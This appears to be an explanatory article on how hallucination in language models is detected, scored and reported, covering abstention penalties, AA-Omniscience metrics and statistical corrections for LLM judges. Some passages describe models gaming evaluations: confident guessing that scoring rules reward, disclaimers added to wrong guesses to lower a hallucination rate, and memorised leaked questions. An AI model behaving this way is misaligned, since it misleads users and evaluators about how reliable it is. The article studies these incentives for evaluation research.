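Different levels of detail have the same effect. In one of their examples, a model dated the launch of a British satellite television service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others. The exact date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. If five samples dated *Frankenstein* to 1818 and five to January 1818, all ten would be right but their semantic entropy would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

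### When detection is possible in principle

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove when a detector can eventually determine whether a model ever produces falsehoods. They consider a countable set X of statements and a countable collection of its subsets L₁, L₂, and so on, each containing the statements that are true in one possible world. K is the subset for the actual world, but the detector doesn't know which subset that is. G is the set of statements the model produces, and the model hallucinates if G contains a statement outside K.

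The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. At each step it can check, for any finite number of statements, whether each belongs to G or to particular sets in the collection. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some step onwards.

The main theorem is that a detector can succeed for every K in the collection and every G if and only if a learner could identify K in the limit from the same true statements. Dana Angluin proved that this is possible exactly when every set L in the collection has a finite subset T such that no proper subset of L in the collection contains T. Few collections meet this condition.

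Detection fails for a set of possible worlds that includes one in which all the statements 1, 2, 3, ... are true and, for each n, one in which only statement n is false. Suppose the model produces every statement. An adversary holds back statement 1 and presents the others until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. If the detector never guesses this, it fails in the world where only statement 1 is false. Otherwise, the adversary presents statement 1, holds back the next statement not yet shown, and repeats the process. If this continues forever, every statement appears, so all are true, but the detector guesses "hallucinates" infinitely often.

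Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which L_i contains the multiples of i, but that example meets the condition. A learner can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, which eventually equals i.

The proof that detection is as hard as identification uses a detector to build a learner that identifies K, the true world. At each step, the learner discards candidate worlds that lack a true statement it has already seen. It then gives the detector each remaining world as if it were a model's output, and discards those the detector flags as hallucinated. This removes worlds that contain statements outside K, and the learner picks the first one left. Conversely, a learner that has identified K can detect hallucinations by checking the model's statements against it.

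A second theorem shows that the detector can succeed for every countable collection if it receives every statement in X with a correct label of true or false. It only has to check whether the model produces any of the statements labelled false.

Both theorems assume that every statement is either true or false, that the training statements contain no errors, that the model answers no prompts, and that the detector has unlimited computing power. These simplifications strengthen the impossibility result, since real detectors face harder conditions, but they make the positive result less useful in practice. The positive theorem does not bound the number of labels needed, and the absence of a detected falsehood so far does not show whether one will appear later.

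The impossibility result also doesn't rule out detectors that are usually right about individual answers, because it concerns a verdict on everything a model produces and requires success in every possible world. Semantic entropy also uses how often the model gives each answer, which the theorem leaves out. Obeso and colleagues' probes need no sources when they run, but they learned from falsehoods labelled using web searches.

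## Scoring wrong answers against admissions of ignorance

A model that is unsure of an answer can abstain by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where guessing a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

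Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of the others. If one model guesses on the other 60, it will get about 46 of the 100 right and 54 wrong. If the second model abstains on those 60, it will get 40 right and none wrong, but its accuracy will be lower.

### The threshold rule

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is

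p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). An evaluator who wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t can set L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 − 1.50 = −1.00 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | No difference |
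| 90% | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | Answer |

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. A model might give the print run of *Frankenstein* as 2,000 in half of its samples and treat that share as its chance of being right. If the penalty is 3, the model should abstain.

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). Three-quarters of a point for abstaining therefore creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty. Exams have long used such rules; India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT are examples.

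The rule helps only if a model can estimate its chance of being right, and models often overestimate it.

### Why tests may encourage fabrication

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests with no penalty for wrong answers help explain why models still hallucinate, by which they mean state falsehoods confidently. They added experiments in a version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

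They first prove that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, leads to errors even if every training text is true. A language model can be used as a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model must then generate invalid statements at a rate of at least about twice this classifier's error rate in telling valid statements from invalid ones.

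Birthdays are hard for language models because no pattern predicts them. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

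The proof applies to models whose probabilities roughly match their training text. Errors are not inevitable for every model, since one that always says "I don't know" makes none. Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain, and developers have reduced errors considerably this way.

Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring holds this progress back. They examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, in which models fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The tenth, WildBench, is graded out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

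Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model abstain more can appear to make it worse. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The benchmark records abstentions separately, but many developers summarise its results by accuracy alone.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
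| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.1 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was therefore less accurate in the ordinary test because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge.

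The claim that test scores influence developers' decisions has the weakest support. The tests clearly reward guessing, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure that influence, or train models under different scoring rules to see whether fabrication fell. Human raters may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Developers train programs on these preferences and use them to score a model's answers during its training, and the paper notes that these programs inherit the raters' bias. Changing the scoring rules of public tests would not remove that bias.

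### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score its answer, which they call an open rubric. For example, the prompt could include the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. (The preprint misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2.) They want the makers of popular tests to adopt this, because separate tests for hallucination get much less attention.

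A model that is told the penalty for wrong answers can guess when they lose no points and abstain when they lose many. Without that information, it can't adjust its caution to the scoring, and the ranking depends partly on which models' default caution happens to suit the evaluator's penalty.

To test the idea, the researchers gave the SimpleQA questions to four models from late 2025 or earlier. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model writes two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point.

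| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 7 right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it for all four models.

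Stating a penalty of 1 improved scores even without the safeguard. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, while Gemini's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. Adding the safeguard raised all four scores further. Without it, the models adjusted far too little when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. They all scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

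Kalai and colleagues report that with open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, they used a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the gains of one or two points there don't show that abstaining can improve accuracy. A hidden penalty of 1 was also enough to make the original safeguard worthwhile for all four models. A better reason to state the penalty is to test whether a model can adjust its caution.

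OpenAI argues that even very accurate models won't remove the need to score wrong answers differently from admissions of ignorance, because some questions have no available answer, however capable the model. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a guess can still earn a point when the search fails.

A harder objection to answer is that users rarely state a threshold, so a model could follow the scoring rules in a test and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and suggest that tests with hidden penalties could measure whether a model recognises which errors are serious. Evaluators would then have to agree on how serious each error is. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually matters less than overstating how many people a lift can carry, but the difference is hard to quantify.

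### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no access to search. They are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how large the penalty is, so the rubric is only partly open.

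A model judge sorts the answers into right (R), partly right (P), wrong (W) and not attempted (N). The main measures are

net score = 100 × (R − W)/(R + P + W + N)

accuracy = R/(R + P + W + N)

hallucination rate = W/(P + W + N).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not right, including admissions of ignorance. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

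Suppose Model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10, while Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Net score | 60 − 30 = 30 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 30/40 = 75% | 10/60 = 17% |
| Score with a penalty of 0.5 | 45 | 35 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −30 | 10 |

The models tie only because the penalty is 1. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5. Under the current rule, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models in the first results.

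Only three models scored above zero at launch, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but got only 16% of the questions right. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong, more than it got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led the same version with 33, according to Artificial Analysis.

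Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 in October. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, revised faulty ones and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower without the easy questions, so a drop from version 1 doesn't mean that a model got worse. The leaders on the benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are as follows.

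| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at a lower setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The rankings differ because accuracy counts all right answers, including lucky guesses, while the hallucination rate depends on what a model does when it doesn't produce the right answer. Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it was wrong on about 22% of questions, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on 5%. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half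 a point. Gemini 4 Argon must have got fewer than half of the questions right, since it made very few errors and still missed the top three on net score.

A model can also get a worse hallucination rate by answering more questions correctly. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions would have a rate of 25%, compared with 17% for Model B, even though both give 10 wrong answers and Model B gives fewer right ones.

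Kalai and colleagues worried that accuracy on the main tests would outweigh separate tests for hallucination. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this by including AA-Omniscience in its general index of model ability. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%.

These weights don't correspond to any single threshold. Model B would gain from attempting one more question if its chance of being right were above about 49%, whereas Model A would need a chance above about 97%. Model A has fewer questions that it didn't get right, so each additional error raises its hallucination rate by more.

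Artificial Analysis has also adapted an existing test, offering an option to decline in a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam.

### What abstention costs users

How much a user loses when a model abstains depends on how easily they can check a guess or find the answer elsewhere. Artificial Analysis' article announcing the *AA-Omniscience* test (2025) notes that in coding, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for the print run of *Frankenstein* can't test an answer of 2,000 that way.

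The SimpleQA experiments give a rough idea of how many right answers users lose when a model declines to guess. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56. If its other answers stayed about the same, only roughly one in ten of the guesses it had withheld was right. By the threshold rule, those guesses would be worth having only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.1 points.

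Claude Opus 4.5 lost more accuracy by abstaining. It had declined about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when prompted to guess. On the same assumption, at least a quarter of the withheld guesses were right. A user who could easily check answers might want to see those guesses.

### Partial and hedged answers

Many answers are hard to classify as right, wrong or abstentions. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of a fuel to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The answer "25" counts as partly right, so it neither raises nor lowers the net score.

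Answers with more detail than the reference also count as partly right, so "March 1818" would earn nothing if the reference were "1818", although SimpleQA's rules would accept it. The grading instructions are not entirely consistent about this, since they accept "100.2 million" for a reference of "100 million" but treat "28.1 million" as only partly right for a reference of 28.

A model could lower its hallucination rate by adding disclaimers to its wrong guesses, which would be an improvement only if readers took the disclaimers seriously. In one of the grading examples, the question is who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. The instructions class a response as not attempted when it admits not knowing but adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. By the same rule, "I don't know, but it may have been 1831" would probably avoid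 a penalty, whereas SimpleQA counts a hedged answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. A model that is unsure of someone's exact birthday might still correctly answer that it is in autumn, and the best response to an ambiguous question may be to ask what the user means. They suggest that a model should give the most useful answer that meets the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 95% confident *Frankenstein* came out in 1818 but only 40% confident of the month should give only the year. If the reference answer is "January 1818", though, a grader following SimpleQA's rules would mark that answer as not attempted, the same grade as "I don't know".

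## What a published hallucination rate measures

AA-Omniscience calculates its hallucination rate only from the questions a model did not answer correctly. Other tests use the same name for a share of claims, answers or attempted questions. Two published rates can therefore differ even if the models behaved identically.

### One set of answers, five rates

Suppose a model receives ten questions about novels. It declines two and answers eight, with five claims in each answer. Two answers get the main point wrong; one contains four false claims and the other contains one. A third answer correctly names Mary Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein* and 1818 as its publication year, but adds a false print run of 2,000 copies.

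| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per claim | 6/40 | 15% |
| Wrong main answers per question | 2/10 | 20% |
| Wrong main answers per attempted question | 2/8 | 25% |
| Answers with any false claim, per answer | 3/8 | 38% |
| Wrong main answers per question not answered correctly | 2/4 | 50% |

*FactNet* (2026) reports wrong answers as a share of attempted questions. GPT-4o's rate was 34.1%. It refused only 2.8% of the questions, so including those in the denominator would lower the rate by just one point. The choice of denominator matters more for a model that refuses more often. In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 21% of all questions and o4-mini on 77%, a gap of 56 points. The gap was 22 points for the questions each model attempted (57% and 79%) and 72 points for the questions each did not get right (25% and 97%).

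Headlines often leave out the denominator. AA-Omniscience calculates its hallucination rate only over the questions a model didn't get right. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a rate of 4.2% "on factual questions" in that test, which a reader would probably take to mean about four wrong answers per 100 questions. The figure also differs from the 11% that Artificial Analysis lists for Gemini 4 Carbon. The 4% on its page belongs to Gemini 4 Argon.

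For long answers, the hallucination rate usually depends most on whether it is counted per claim or per answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that answer legal questions from retrieved passages. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. On questions about the EU's data protection law, GPT-5 with a keyword search hallucinated 1.5% of its claims, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. GPT-4 with a different search method had twice the rate per claim, 3.0%, but the same rate per answer. Its answers averaged 6.9 claims, compared with 17.9 for GPT-5, so each answer had fewer claims that could be hallucinated.

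Even a rate per claim can be calculated in two ways, by pooling all the claims or by averaging the rates of individual answers. The counts that Das and colleagues publish for GPT-5 imply 51 hallucinated claims among about 2,670, or 1.9%. They report 1.5%, which is probably the average across answers and so gives a short answer as much weight as a long one.

A hallucination rate also depends on which errors it counts. On the Arabic questions in *HalluScore* (2026), GPT-5 had a "factual" hallucination rate of 25.15% and a "faithfulness" rate of 0.73%. Das and colleagues report both a broad rate and a stricter one that counts only contradicted claims. For GPT-5 with keyword search, the share of affected answers on data protection is 20.1% by the broad rate and 10.7% by the stricter one. On a civil code in French, however, the stricter rate is higher (16.6% against 8.3%). This would be impossible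 if both rates used the same verdicts, so they must also differ in some other way.

### From 1% to over 60%

Fan and colleagues point out that models in the GPT-5 family can have a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact without web access. On HALLUHARD, GPT-5 with thinking averaged 64.8%, also without web access. The tests differ in at least three ways that could explain the gap.

A published hallucination rate depends partly on how well known the test topics are. LongFact asks about subjects that many web pages cover, while half of HALLUHARD's research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Fan and colleagues examined rarity separately with 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about ones that don't exist. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave false answers more often about the obscure ones. They suggest that a model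 has usually learned a little about an obscure work, so a guess has some chance of being right.

HALLUHARD also requires citations, so a true claim that would pass on LongFact fails if its citation doesn't support it.

Its judge is also stricter. It fails claims that are only partly supported and can read whole documents, while LongFact's original checker, SAFE, may accept a false claim because of an ambiguous phrase in a search extract.

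Neither figure involved web search, so search access can't explain this gap. Search access did lower the average HALLUHARD rates of both models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without it. They did not vary all these conditions one at a time, and the two published rates don't show how much each condition contributes.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Suppose Model A makes 2,000 claims, of which 100, or 5%, are false. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 85 of the false claims and 190 of the 1,900 true ones. If π is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the observed rate r is

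r = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.75%.

The observed rate is almost three times the true one, and only 85 of the 275 flags, or 31%, are right. Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (r + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1) = (0.1375 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 5%.

This judge would report 10% for a model that never made a false claim. It overstates true rates below 40% and understates those above.

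The equation also helps interpret very low rates. If a judge reports a rate of 1% on LongFact, it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of the sound claims, but it could be missing many of the faulty ones. If it never flagged a sound claim and caught half the faulty ones, the true rate would be 2%.

Judge errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Model B makes false claims at a rate of 8%, which is higher than Model A's rate, but its style causes fewer false alarms, so the judge's specificity on Model B's claims is 0.95.

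| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims among 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 160 (8%) |
| False claims flagged | 85 | 136 |
| True claims flagged | 190 | 92 |
| Observed rate | 13.75% | 11.4% |

Model B now looks better. Correcting each rate with the right specificity recovers the true rates, 5% for Model A and 8% for Model B. But if the evaluator measures the judge only on Model A and uses the same figures for both models, Model B's corrected rate is (0.114 − 0.10)/0.75, or 1.9%, which is further from the true 8% than the uncorrected 11.4%.

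Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts when Mistral Large was the judge. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

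The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 is no better than guessing. The correction formula divides by J, so when J is small, any error in the numerator becomes much larger.

### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled. Putting these estimates into the formula gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and first served to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is about

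[r(1 − r)/n + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of machine-judged claims, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound claims in the human sample. (Their paper defines sensitivity for correct answers, so its two terms are the other way round.)

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate in the sample, and adjusts the large machine-judged set by that amount:

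π ≈ r + (h − r′),

where h is the share of the sample that people mark as faulty and r′ is the share that the judge flags there. Suppose people label another 400 of Model A's claims, chosen at random, and find 24 faulty (6%). The judge flags 20 of those 24 and 39 of the 376 sound claims, 14.75% in all. It therefore flags 8.75 points too many, and subtracting this from 13.75% gives 5%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the machine verdicts count:

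π ≈ h + λ(r − r′).

With λ = 0 the machine verdicts have no effect, and with λ = 1 the formula is the same as before. The best value depends on the judge and the sample sizes, and here it is about 0.25. The table compares the methods on this example. The margins come from applying the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues' paper and in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, to Model A's true rates.

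| Method | Estimate | Typical 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 machine verdicts, uncorrected | 13.75% | ±1.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.6% | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.0% | ±3.4 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 6.0% | ±2.1 points |
| PPI++ | 5.75% | ±1.9 points |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin, but the true rate of 5% is far outside it. With this judge and so few false claims, the 2,000 machine verdicts make PPI++ only slightly more precise than the human labels alone. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, the PPI++ margin would be about ±1.3 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take roughly 1,150 of them.

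Lee and colleagues also found that the Rogan–Gladen correction improves on human labels alone only when the judge is accurate enough. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of answers, but even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. But Rogan–Gladen has a practical advantage when evaluators include extra errors in the human-labeled sample to learn how the judge handles them. It still works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in that sample as in the outputs being evaluated, whereas prediction-powered inference generally becomes biased.

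Neither method can make up for a very poor judge. On the biology questions, PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. In such cases, Fiedler recommends making weaker claims rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

### Claims from one answer are not independent

The margins above are valid only if each claim is a separate piece of evidence, and claims from the same answer usually aren't. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography it writes may be wrong, and if a search returns the wrong law, several claims may be based on it.

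In real outputs, errors cluster in some answers. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of questions about documents, found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses, and those 12 averaged between two and three each. In Das and colleagues' tests on the civil code, another system with GPT-5 produced 71 hallucinated claims in 168 answers, and 21 of them were in three answers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for this:

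SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score over n items, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same group. If items in a group tend to be wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

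When items come in groups of equal size k, with a correlation ρ between items in a group, the variance of the measured rate is about 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if the items were independent. HALLUHARD's rate for research questions comes from up to 1,500 claims in only 100 conversations. At a rate of 30%, the margin of error would be ±2.3 points if all 1,500 claims were independent. With k = 15 and ρ = 0.2, the variance would be 3.8 times as large and the margin ±4.5 points. This value of ρ is invented, since Fan and colleagues don't report one.

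*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating margins of error, points out that many published rates don't have one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model makes no errors on 20 questions, that formula gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of zero, although a true rate of up to about 14% is compatible with the result.

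Two models that answer the same questions should be compared question by question. They tend to get the same questions wrong, so part of the variation cancels out. If their standard errors are equal and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them this way halves the variance of the difference.

### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when the best models are so close to a perfect score that it no longer separates them. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports rates from a leaderboard on which the company Vectara checks answers against a supplied source. The rates were 1.8% for GPT-4, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.4% for GPT-5. If GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered separate sets of questions, establishing the difference of 0.09 percentage points between them would take about 135,000 answers from each. A slight change in the judge's specificity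 could also produce that difference.

Faulty test questions also limit what a published rate can measure. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions may be faulty, which could account for more than half of the model's remaining errors.

Test makers can replace easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience, but scores from before and after the change are not comparable. They can also choose questions that models have failed. The resulting rate is a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions, and it may be unfair to the models whose failures were used to select the questions.

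Leaked questions cause the opposite problem, because a low rate may show only that the model memorised questions and answers in its training text. One check is to keep some questions private and compare scores on the two sets. Across 86 models, net scores on AA-Omniscience's public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than on its private ones, so there was no sign that leaks had helped models in general when version 1.1 came out. A leak could still have helped one or two models without showing in the average, and the public questions may still enter training text later.

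Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models consistently solve easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts are new, and only about a fifth of them are public. The exam does not measure fabrication, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

It still shows how much a failure rate depends on what counts as one trial. The prompts come in groups of four similar tasks. The top five models failed on 2% to 4% of single attempts. When a model had to succeed on every attempt at every task in a group, those five failed on an average of 14.2% of groups. If that means four attempts at each task, and each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, they would have failed on 39% of groups. Failures on these tasks therefore seem to cluster too.

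A user who asks one question cares about the rate per attempt, while a company that runs the same task thousands of times may care more about the stricter rate. Kelly and colleagues chose each group's starting prompt partly because at least one of five models had failed it, so neither rate describes easy tasks in general.

### What a rate should come with

Readers of a published hallucination rate need to know what counted as a hallucination, what the denominator was, how the evaluator treated refusals, what the questions were like, and whether the model could search or had to cite sources. If a model judged the answers, evaluators should measure its sensitivity and specificity on answers from the model under test. Fiedler adds that evaluators should state whether the rate is raw or corrected and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes.

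For Model A, a usable report could be as short as this:

> An estimated 5.75% of the claims in Model A's answers are false (95% interval 3% to 8%, allowing for clustering within answers). Model A answered 480 of 520 unpublished questions about novels and declined 40. It had no web access and did not have to cite sources. We took five claims from each answer. A model judge flagged 13.75% of the 2,000 claims from 400 answers. People labelled the 400 claims from the other 80 answers, which were chosen at random. Among these 400 claims, the judge flagged 20 of the 24 false ones and passed 337 of the 376 true ones. We combined the two sets with PPI++ to get the estimate.

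This still doesn't show how many answers contained a false claim. Evaluators could solve that by publishing each verdict with its question and answer, so readers can calculate the rate they need.
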